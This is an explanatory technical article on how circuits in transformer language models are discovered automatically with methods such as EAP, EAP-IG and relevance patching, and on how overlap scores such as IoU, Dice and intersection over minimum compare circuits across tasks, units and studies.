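# Measuring the overlap between automatically discovered circuits in language models

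## Circuits, how they are found, and why people compare them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, a circuit is a small part of one model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers traced many of the early circuits by hand. Automated methods now score every part of the model and keep the parts with the highest scores, which makes it practical to collect circuits for many tasks and compare them. Researchers usually report the overlap as a single figure, the share of parts that two circuits have in common. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on how they built the two circuits.

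### The model as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and one MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

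*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through the whole model, which every attention head and MLP block reads from and adds its output to. Because the outputs are summed, a second-layer head's output is still a term in the sum at the eleventh layer, where any component can read it. The computation graph therefore has a node for each head and MLP block, and an edge from each node to every node downstream of it.

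GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each. That makes 156 nodes in its computational graph, or 158 with the input embeddings and the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges. This total comes out exactly if each head has three separate inputs: its queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and its values, which determine what it copies from there. There are then 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks, and 157 into the logits.

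A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Ideally it is the smallest one that behaves like the whole model on the task.

### From two prompts to a score for every edge

For example, one of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues used is subject–verb agreement. The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should favour "are". The corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", after which it should favour "is". The metric, M, is the total probability of the verb forms that agree with the clean subject minus the total probability of those that do not. Across 2,000 such sentence openings, GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on the clean prompts and −0.16 on the corrupted ones.

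The corrupted prompt affects which components the method finds. Any component that behaves identically on both prompts gets no score, even if the model depends on it, so the pair identifies the components that handle number but misses most of those that, say, detect that a verb should come next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Their example is indirect object identification (IOI), where the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and the answer is "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces one of these two names with a random one, the task becomes choosing "Mary" over a random name, which is a different problem from producing "Mary".

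The direct way to score an edge is activation patching, which runs the model on the clean prompt but gives that one edge the value it had in the corrupted run, then measures how much M changes. A large change means the edge matters. This method takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own run, which means 32,491 runs for one pair of prompts and about 65 million for all 2,000 pairs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. Write $s$ for the clean prompt, $z_u$ for the output of node $u$ on it, and $z'_u$ for the output of the same node on the corrupted prompt. Turn the metric into a loss, $L = -M$. The estimated change in loss from corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

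$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

The first factor is how much the signal on the edge would change. The second is the gradient of the loss at the input of $v$, which measures how quickly the loss changes for a very small step in each direction. Their product is a linear estimate of the effect of the full change. All edges leaving $u$ share the same difference, and all edges entering $v$ share the same gradient, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute every score.

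A linear estimate fails wherever the loss is flat at the clean prompt. Suppose the loss depends on one activation $a$ as $\max(0, 1-a)$, and $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero. With Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a popular metric, this happens for every edge. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the normal one. On an unpatched run the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses task-specific metrics for this reason.

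Hanna and colleagues repaired the fault with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and the clean prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{T}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

$z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the input embeddings of the two prompts, $T$ is the number of steps, and the derivative is again with respect to the input of $v$. With $T = 1$, the only point on the path is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to plain EAP. In the toy example with $T = 5$, if $a$ changes evenly along the path, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is −1 at the first two and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4 and the score is −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues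 also chose five steps, after finding that any number above two gave circuits of similar quality on the three tasks they tried.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP mostly does not come from more accurate estimates of the true patching effects. Hanna and colleagues found large errors in both methods, and EAP's ranking of the complete list of edges agreed better with real patching than EAP-IG's did. But EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the patching scores (above 0.8 on every task), and it did better on roughly the top 50 edges. The order of the top edges determines the circuit, because most of the 32,491 edges are close to irrelevant for any one task.

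Two other common families of methods are relevance patching and mask learning. Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules that distribute the model's output among its components, layer by layer. Mask-learning methods train a value between 0 and 1 for every edge, with one penalty for changing the model's output and another for values above 0, then round each value to 1 (in the circuit) or 0 (out of it).

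### Ranking, cutting and pruning

Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, because an edge that lowers the metric is as much a part of the mechanism as one that raises it. They then choose a number $k$ and keep the top $k$ edges.

Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave some nodes without an incoming or outgoing edge. If the edge from A to B scores 0.9 and B's only outgoing edge, to the logits, scores 0.1, a short list keeps the first edge and drops the second, so B's output never reaches the logits. A node with no incoming edge in the circuit receives only corrupted inputs, so its output is the same as in the corrupted run and including it has no effect. Pruning removes nodes that lack incoming or outgoing edges, along with any edges they do have, and repeats until no such nodes remain.

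Hanna and colleagues prevent the first fault by growing the circuit backwards, starting with only the logits node. At each step, the algorithm considers every edge outside the circuit that ends at a node already in it, adds the one with the highest absolute score, and includes the node at its other end. In the example, A's edge to B becomes eligible only after B's edge to the logits has been added. This prevents childless nodes, but parentless nodes can still arise, so pruning remains necessary. The procedure is greedy, taking the best eligible edge at each step and never reconsidering, so it may add a strong path late or never if the path's last edge has a low score. Hanna and colleagues suspect that no efficient exact solution exists, and they report that greedy selection gave more faithful circuits than simply taking the top $k$ edges.

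The agreement task shows how much pruning can remove. At 100 and 200 edges, the EAP circuit had so many parentless heads that pruning left nothing. At 1,000 edges, pruning left 807 edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and the circuit does not work without that edge. A circuit's nominal size can differ a good deal from its size after pruning, so anyone who compares two circuits needs the pruned sizes.

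### Faithfulness

A high score is only an estimate for one edge in isolation, so the finished circuit needs a test of its own. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. If $i_e$ is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it, node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is now the output of $u$ in the run under way, which may itself rest on partly corrupted inputs. With every edge inside the circuit this is an ordinary clean run. With none, it is the corrupted run.

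Let $m$ be the value of the metric under this treatment, $b$ the whole model's value on clean prompts and $b'$ its value on corrupted ones. Normalised faithfulness is

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Faithfulness is 1 for a circuit that matches the full model and 0 for one that adds nothing. For agreement, $b$ is 0.16 and $b'$ is −0.16, so a circuit needs $m$ of at least 0.112 to reach a faithfulness of 85%, the threshold Hanna and colleagues set when they compared circuits across tasks. They aimed to reach it with 1 to 2% of the model's edges, roughly 325 to 650.

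The same faithfulness score can mean different things on different tasks. On agreement, a circuit with no preference between singular and plural verbs has $m = 0$ and a faithfulness of 0.5. On IOI, a circuit with no preference scores about 0, because the corrupted baseline is already near zero (0.03, against 3.80 for clean prompts). A score of 0.5 on IOI instead means that the circuit's preference is about half as strong as the full model's.

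Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that lower the metric. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues give each discovery method two scores across a range of circuit sizes, one for how high faithfulness is and one for how close it is to 1.

Researchers replace the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, each component's average activation over a dataset, or zeros. A known risk of using zeros is that they may be unlike anything the model normally produces, which can break the model even when the removed component was unimportant.

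### What the comparison is for

Researchers can use overlap to check a new discovery method. If they have already worked out a circuit for a task by hand, a good automated method should find much the same parts, and EAP does recover the nodes of hand-made circuits well. But a circuit can contain most of those nodes and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. The same test gave 51% on a task where the model must complete "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later date. The hand-made circuit can also be a flawed reference, since the one for IOI leaves out MLP blocks altogether.

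Mueller and colleagues avoid relying on a doubtful reference circuit by training a model to contain a known IOI circuit. They then measure how reliably a method ranks true edges above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Their two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from scoring edges at random. They suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples, and that patching edges one at a time can miss their combined effects.

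A second possible use of overlap is to predict the side effects of changing a model. Li and Subramani point out that an edit to a weight matrix may disturb every behaviour that relies on it. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tested the idea on patterns of propositional logic, such as inferring "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C". They found an EAP circuit for each pattern, fine-tuned the model on a few examples of one pattern, and measured the change in accuracy on the others. The closer two circuits were, the larger the change, under three different measures of distance. Lei and colleagues call this a law and describe the relation as proportional, but a negative correlation with a fitted line is not enough to support either claim. They also record the size of the change without its sign, so an edit that improves another pattern counts as interference.

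Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, did keep track of direction. They fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on a dissimilar one, for instance training on sentiment classification and testing on translation. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more of their EAP components. Because this is only a correlation, they also froze the shared components and fine-tuned everything else, which recovered part of the lost performance. But freezing any sizeable part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it, so the result would be stronger evidence about shared components if freezing an equal number of other components helped less.

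People most often compare circuits to explain how a model works. If two tasks use the same parts, the model may solve them in the same way. This inference depends on how the shared parts are counted, which overlap score turns the count into a percentage, and whether one task's circuit can do the other task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task of naming the colour of an object from earlier in the prompt. They kept the top 2% of attention heads for each task and found 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, in common. They took this, together with evidence on what the heads do, as a sign that the two tasks share most of one algorithm. In an appendix, they acknowledged that the criteria for counting a component as part of a circuit were "not very well defined", and they left quantifying overlap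 to future work.

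## Choosing what to count: heads and MLP blocks, edges, neurons or features

The same two circuits can look similar or almost unrelated, depending on the unit of comparison. Hanna and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit that met their 85% faithfulness threshold, then computed the intersection over union (IoU) for every pair of circuits. IoU is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Every pair scored at least 0.25 when they counted nodes, but pairs often scored between 0.05 and 0.15 when they counted edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) later compared circuits for formal (grammatical) and functional language tasks and found a similar median edge IoU of 0.11.

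### Why circuits share more nodes than edges

An edge can be in both circuits only if the nodes at its two ends are too, but two circuits can share every node and still have few edges in common. For example, suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, in successive layers. On one task, the signal runs from the input through A, B and C in turn to the logits. On another, it follows two separate paths from the input to the logits, one through A and then C, and the other through B alone. Both circuits contain all three heads, so their node IoU is 1. The first circuit has four edges and the second has five, with only two in common (input to A, and C to the logits), so the edge IoU is 2/7, or 0.29.

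Circuit size adds to the difference. A few hundred edges are a tiny share of the edges in GPT-2 small, but they can easily touch half of its nodes, so even unrelated circuits will tend to share many nodes.

The choice of what to count can change which tasks seem related. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks was to name the category of a word, as in "diamonds, and other", where the answer is "gems". Counting nodes gave this task an IoU of 0.58 with naming the country of a capital city, close to the 0.64 between two versions of the year-completion task. When edges were counted instead, the two year-completion versions still stood out, at about 0.4, but the category and capital tasks did not. The model may be using many of the same components for both of those tasks while passing information between them differently.

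The terms "node" and "edge" need definitions. Merullo and colleagues, for example, counted only heads when they found 78% in common between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In a preliminary look at larger models, they compared the ten most important heads for each task and found that five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Heads that copy a token from the prompt to the output still seemed to play a role in both tasks, so two tasks may rely on the same kind of head without sharing any individual heads.

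The total number of edges depends on how finely the graph divides each head's inputs. Merging each head's query, key and value edges cuts the total for GPT-2 small from 32,491 to 11,611. If the circuits for two tasks send the same signal to the same head, one through its queries and the other through its keys, they share that edge only after the merge.

Some papers use "edge" in a different sense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it means a link between tokens inside one head's attention pattern. The paper compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to attend to fewer tokens. The two models shared 40 to 50% of their top heads on two tasks, but only 5 to 10% of their attention edges on general web text. The edge figure is therefore not comparable with an IoU over a computation graph.

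A high node overlap can also come from the way a program breaks ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. Overlap was low for groups of edges, sometimes close to a random baseline, but high for the top ten heads. The head overlap fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, picks the same tied heads in both models whether or not those heads matter.

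### Counting each token position separately

Every head and MLP block runs at every token of the prompt, and the graphs described so far merge each component's runs into one node. A position-specific graph has a separate node for each component at each token. If one task uses an edge at the third token and another task uses the same edge at the seventh, the two circuits share that edge in the merged graph but not in the position-specific graph.

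Merging positions can also put the wrong edges in a circuit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways this happens:

- Scores can cancel. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at the next has a total of 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3.
- Small scores can add up. An edge that scores 1.5 at both tokens beats one that scores 2 and 0, even though the second edge has the largest single effect.

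One test of cancellation ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, taking absolute values before summing over positions in one ranking and after summing in the other. This choice changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while switching to a different subset of the data changed only 3.9%.

One method scores each edge at each token position and adds edges that link a head at one token to the same head at later tokens. The graph therefore grows with the length of the prompt. For a 15-token prompt, it has roughly 15 times as many edges as a graph that ignores position, not counting the links between tokens.

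Position-specific circuits require aligned prompts. Averaging an edge's score at a given position over a dataset makes sense only if the token there plays the same role in every example. Some datasets meet this condition because every prompt comes from one template. For the rest, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the subject span. They add up the scores within each span and treat the span as a single position. The spans must come in the same order in every example.

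Comparing circuits across two tasks is harder, because both tasks need the same position labels, and there is no obvious way to align an addition problem with a science question. The comparison works well for close variants of one task. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how models detect mistakes in worked arithmetic, where the mistake is either in the calculation or in the final answer. The prompts came from eight templates with shared position labels. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for mistakes in the calculation had 245 edges and the circuit for mistakes in the answer had 53. The two circuits shared 49 edges, which connect the same components at the same labelled positions.

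Any random baseline must come from the same kind of graph as the circuits it is compared with. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, draws its random edges from each task's full set of position-specific edges.

### Li and Subramani's comparison of components and neurons

Li and Subramani provide the most direct evidence on the choice of unit. They ran the same procedure on whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and on individual MLP neurons, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

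There were six tasks, each with its own way of corrupting the prompt:

| Task | What the model does | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two two-digit numbers | A different addition problem |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluates an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One element changed so that the answer flips |
| IOI | Names the person who receives something | The two names swapped |
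| CopyColors | Answers a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, given in the prompt | The answer options reordered |
| ARC Easy | Answers easier multiple-choice science questions | The answer options reordered |
| ARC Challenge | Answers harder multiple-choice science questions | The answer options reordered |

For each task, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). The metric was the log-probability of the correct answer. They summed each unit's scores over token positions, so positive and negative effects could cancel. The top K% of units formed each example's circuit, with K set to 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30.

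They then combined the 1,000 circuits into one consensus circuit per task. Write $C_i$ for the circuit of example $i$ and $n$ for the number of examples. The consensus circuit at threshold $P$ contains every unit that appears in at least that share of the examples:

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \right\}$$

The bracketed term is 1 if unit $c$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. To see how well the consensus circuit represents single examples, they measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

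$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For instance, Llama 3.2 3B has 700 components, so a circuit at K = 10% has 70. If 62 of them are also in the consensus circuit, reuse for that example is 88.6%.

Li and Subramani define a circuit by its nodes alone, so their overlap figures have no bearing on edges. Their main results use K = 10% and P = 50%:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
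|---|---|---|
| IoU between different tasks (EAP-IG) | 0.56 on average | At most 0.19, except 0.35 to 0.56 for the two ARC tasks |
| Median reuse across examples (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse across examples (RelP) | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Component overlap was high even between tasks with no obvious connection. In the Gemma models, every pair of EAP-IG circuits had an IoU of at least 0.62, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical. RelP gave lower component overlap, about 0.38 on average.

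In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the Addition circuit had a much larger share of its components than of its neurons in common with other tasks' circuits. On average, it shared 20 components with another task's circuit, while 4 were only in the Addition circuit and 3 only in the other. At the neuron level, the circuits shared 25 neurons, with 826 only in Addition's and 2,413 only in the other.

IoUs from different studies are hard to compare, even when both count nodes. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared string-editing tasks and found node IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 between the related operations of reversing, swapping and shifting, and 0.20 to 0.30 for most other pairs. Li and Subramani's average is higher, at 0.56, even though it includes dissimilar pairs such as addition and science questions.

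The drawback of finer units is that they vary much more from one example to the next. Under EAP-IG, the consensus circuit for a typical task covered most of each example's components but only about 4% of its neurons. The contrast was starker at stricter thresholds. At P = 85%, mean reuse was 60.8% for components and effectively zero for neurons.

### Superposition and shared components

Circuits made of coarse units overlap partly because each unit does many things. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can share a block even if they use entirely different neurons in it.

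*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, explains that a network can use superposition to represent more features than it has dimensions, storing them in overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. This works because only a few features are active at any one time. A head's output can therefore carry information for many tasks, and Li and Subramani point out that two tasks relying on different features in the same head or block will share that component. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated features, so even a shared neuron is weak evidence of a shared feature.

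If superposition were the whole explanation, features should be a better unit than neurons, since each would have one meaning. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They treat each unit as a feature.

Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using published autoencoders with 425,984 features in total. At K = 10% and P = 50%, mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the gain over neurons came from Addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. On the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 12.5% for features and 10.5% for neurons. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave no higher reuse on the three tasks tested.

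This evidence comes from one model, and the autoencoders failed to capture between 6 and 53% of the variance in its activations, depending on the layer. The K values for neurons and features also mean different things, because K is a percentage of all neurons but only of the features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

Feature overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features for four tasks that a model solves from information in the prompt. Two types of autoencoder gave more overlap between these tasks than a third, and the highest IoU with one of those two was 0.40. None of the features selected for these tasks were also selected for a task about cities and their countries, with any type tested.

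### What low neuron overlap means

Low overlap between neuron circuits may mean that the tasks use different neurons. It may also mean that the method picks neurons unreliably, in which case two circuits for the same task could overlap just as little.

There is some evidence that the neuron circuits for different tasks are really separate. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit usually harmed performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. The two ARC tasks also had much higher neuron overlap than any other pair, which would be unlikely if the selection were mostly noise. But their overlap may not reflect scientific knowledge. The corrupted prompts only reorder the answer options, so the circuits are likely to favour neurons that link the right option to its letter.

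The low reuse across examples is evidence against this, as is the IoU of only 0.16 between the EAP-IG and RelP neuron circuits for the same task. But the consensus circuit can still be stable when reuse is low. With 1,000 examples, the standard error on how often a neuron appears is at most 1.6 percentage points, so most of the consensus circuit should stay the same in a fresh sample from the same dataset.

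Low reuse isn't necessarily noise either, because examples of one task can depend on different units. In the feature experiment, removing the 256 features that IOI examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

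The consensus threshold lowers neuron IoU regardless of what else lowers it. A neuron joins a task's consensus circuit only if it appears in at least a share P of the task's examples. Neuron circuits shrank by a factor of 5 to 10 when P rose from 50% to 75%, so most neurons in the 50% circuits appeared in only 50 to 75% of examples. At P = 50%, a neuron that appears in 55% of one task's examples and 45% of another's counts as unshared, although both tasks use it about equally often.

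The other is circuit size. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for CopyColors has 6,874 neurons and the one for ARC Challenge has 173. Even if all 173 were also in the CopyColors circuit, the IoU would be only 0.025. One circuit could therefore contain much of the other despite the near-zero scores between these tasks.

Even two good circuits for the same task can have low overlap. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that were both 100% accurate but had only 96 of 2,351 edges in common. Their search penalised reused edges, so the result shows that such pairs exist, but not how often ordinary methods would find them. It is still a reason to doubt that low overlap between the circuits for two tasks means the model solves them differently.

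### Matching the unit to the question

Counting heads and MLP blocks is useful for studying the side effects of editing a whole component, because the edit can affect tasks that use different neurons inside it. High overlap at this level is a reason to test the other tasks after an edit, but it is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

Edges are better for testing whether information follows the same route in both circuits, provided that both treat queries, keys and values the same way. Position-specific edges also show where in the prompt each step happens. They are worth the extra work when the tasks are close variants whose prompts line up, but are hard to justify when the position labels would be arbitrary.

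Neurons and features are the natural choice for finding components that one task uses and others do not. A low IoU at this level should be reported with the reuse figure and the sizes of both circuits, because a consensus circuit may contain only 4% of the components the method selected for a typical example. Feature circuits must also come from the same autoencoder, since a feature in one autoencoder has no fixed counterpart in another.

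## How the overlap scores work and where they disagree

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they can describe the overlap between two circuits with three counts: the number of units in circuit A, the number in circuit B, and the number in both. Most overlap scores divide the number of shared units by some combination of the two circuit sizes. The choice of denominator greatly affects the score when one circuit is much larger than the other.

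The table applies the common scores to two pairs of circuits. In the first pair, A has 200 edges and B has 1,000, including all of A's. In the second, each circuit has 300 edges, and they share 100. $\lvert A \rvert$ is the number of edges in A, $A \cap B$ is the set of edges in both circuits, and $A \cup B$ is the set of edges in either.

| Score | Formula | Symmetric? | 200 edges inside 1,000 | 300 and 300, with 100 in common |
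|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU (Jaccard index) | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert / \lvert A \cup B \rvert$ | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dice | $2\lvert A \cap B \rvert / (\lvert A \rvert + \lvert B \rvert)$ | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Intersection over minimum (IoM) | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert / \min(\lvert A \rvert, \lvert B \rvert)$ | Yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Directed recall, A in B | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert / \lvert A \rvert$ | No | 1.00 | 0.33 |
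| Directed recall, B in A | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert / \lvert B \rvert$ | No | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Top-n overlap | Edges in both top-n lists, divided by n | Yes | Depends on the rankings | 0.33 at n = 300 |

All of these scores run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1.

### What each score measures

IoU falls whenever one circuit has an edge that the other lacks, no matter which one has it, so it gives 0.20 for both pairs in the table. Yet in one pair the first circuit lies entirely inside the second, while in the other pair most of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

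IoU is also easy to misread as the share of one circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which is higher. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, each made of the top 5% of edges. The average IoU ranges from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation, and the paper describes this as at most a moderate fraction of the edges. But two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges at an IoU of 0.66, and still share 46% at an IoU of 0.30.

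Dice gives that percentage directly when the circuits are the same size. If $J$ is the IoU and $D$ is the Dice score, then

$$D = \frac{2J}{1+J} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \frac{D}{2-D}$$

Dice is therefore IoU on a different scale. Both scores always rank pairs of circuits in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing, but a Dice score can be up to 0.17 higher than the IoU for the same pair. The conversion works for single pairs but not for averages. For example, two pairs with IoUs of 0 and 1 have the same average IoU as two pairs with IoUs of 0.5, but the average Dice score is 0.5 for the first two pairs and 0.67 for the second two.

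IoM is the share of the smaller circuit that is also in the larger one. It is the right score for detecting when one circuit contains the other, but it doesn't account for the larger circuit's size. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit gets an IoM of 1, though a circuit that large would contain many small circuits by chance. An IoM score on its own also doesn't show which circuit is smaller.

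Directed recall requires choosing the direction of comparison in advance. IoM is always the larger of the two recalls, and Dice is their harmonic mean. *Skill Path* (2024), a study of circuits for basic language skills, uses directed recall to compare graphs by checking whether each edge in one skill's graph also appears in the other's. This suits questions such as whether the circuit for a complex task contains the circuit for a simpler one. Recall in one direction doesn't determine recall in the other, so a recall of 1.0 for A in B is consistent with both two identical circuits and the first pair in the table. A high recall also doesn't show that B's circuit can perform A's task, which requires a separate experiment to test.

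A percentage given without a definition could be any of these scores. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for IOI and the colour task have 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, in common. If 32 is the number of heads that appear in at least one of the circuits, the IoU is 0.78. If each circuit has 32 heads, the IoU is 25/39, or 0.64. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate up or down, avoids this ambiguity by reporting both the IoU and the fraction of each circuit in common. When the circuits are limited to 5% of edges, those for low and high anchors have roughly two thirds of their edges in common, which is an IoU of about 0.5 if the circuits are the same size.

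### Unequal sizes put a ceiling on IoU

Two circuits cannot have more edges in common than the smaller one contains, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. IoU therefore has a maximum:

$$J \le \frac{\min(\lvert A \rvert, \lvert B \rvert)}{\max(\lvert A \rvert, \lvert B \rvert)}$$

A pair reaches this ceiling only when one circuit lies entirely inside the other. More generally, if $r$ is the smaller size divided by the larger and $M$ is the IoM, then

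$$J = \frac{Mr}{1 + r - Mr}$$

With an IoM of 0.9, the IoU is 0.82 for circuits of equal size, 0.43 if one is twice as large as the other, and 0.09 if one is ten times as large. The highest possible IoU is 1 when researchers keep the same number of edges for every task, at least before pruning. It can be far lower when they keep the smallest circuit that reaches a set faithfulness, because some tasks need many more edges than others.

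In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations and learned a mask over its neuron activations for each one. Most pairs of circuits have IoUs of 0.20 to 0.30, but the circuits for reverse, swap (exchange the first and last symbols) and shift (move the first symbol to the end) have IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 with each other and IoMs of around 0.60. For circuits of equal size, an IoM of 0.60 corresponds to an IoU of 0.43, so these three must be fairly similar in size, and their high IoM is not the result of a small circuit sitting inside a big one.

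The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, with about 13% of the model's activations, and Mondorf and colleagues report that most of it lies inside the other circuits. The largest circuit, which prepends one string to another, has 39%. Even if the prepend circuit contained all of the copy circuit, their IoU could not exceed 0.34.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the larger circuits reflect more complex operations. This may be true, but some of the difference in size probably comes from how they trained the masks. They used a size penalty ten times weaker for the four operations on two strings than for the six operations on a single string. In a separate test, weakening the penalty by the same factor enlarged the copy circuit from 13.3 to 16.2% of activations and the circuit for repeating a string from 19.9 to 32.4%. The weaker penalty therefore probably also explains some of the low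 IoU between the two groups.

### When IoU and IoM rank models differently

The scores disagree more clearly in work by Bertolazzi and colleagues. In four models, they compared a circuit that detects mistakes in the calculation with one that detects mistakes in the final answer. They took the intersection and the union of the two circuits separately at each token position.

| Model | Circuit sizes | Edges in both | Edges in either | Ceiling on IoU | Reported IoU | Reported IoM |
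|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53 and 245 | 49 | 249 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 22 and 64 | 20 | 66 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 111 and 113 | 83 | 141 | About 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini | About 258 and 317 | 235 | 340 | About 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

(The sizes for the last three models follow from the edge counts and the IoM.)

Qwen-2.5-1.5B has the lowest IoU of the four models but the highest IoM. Llama-3.2-3B has the lowest IoM, even though its IoU is almost three times that of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the variation in IoU mainly to circuit size. This explanation fits the two Qwen models, which both reach about 90% of the highest IoU possible given the sizes of their circuits. The two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B are almost the same size, so its lower IoM means that about a quarter of each circuit is absent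 from the other.

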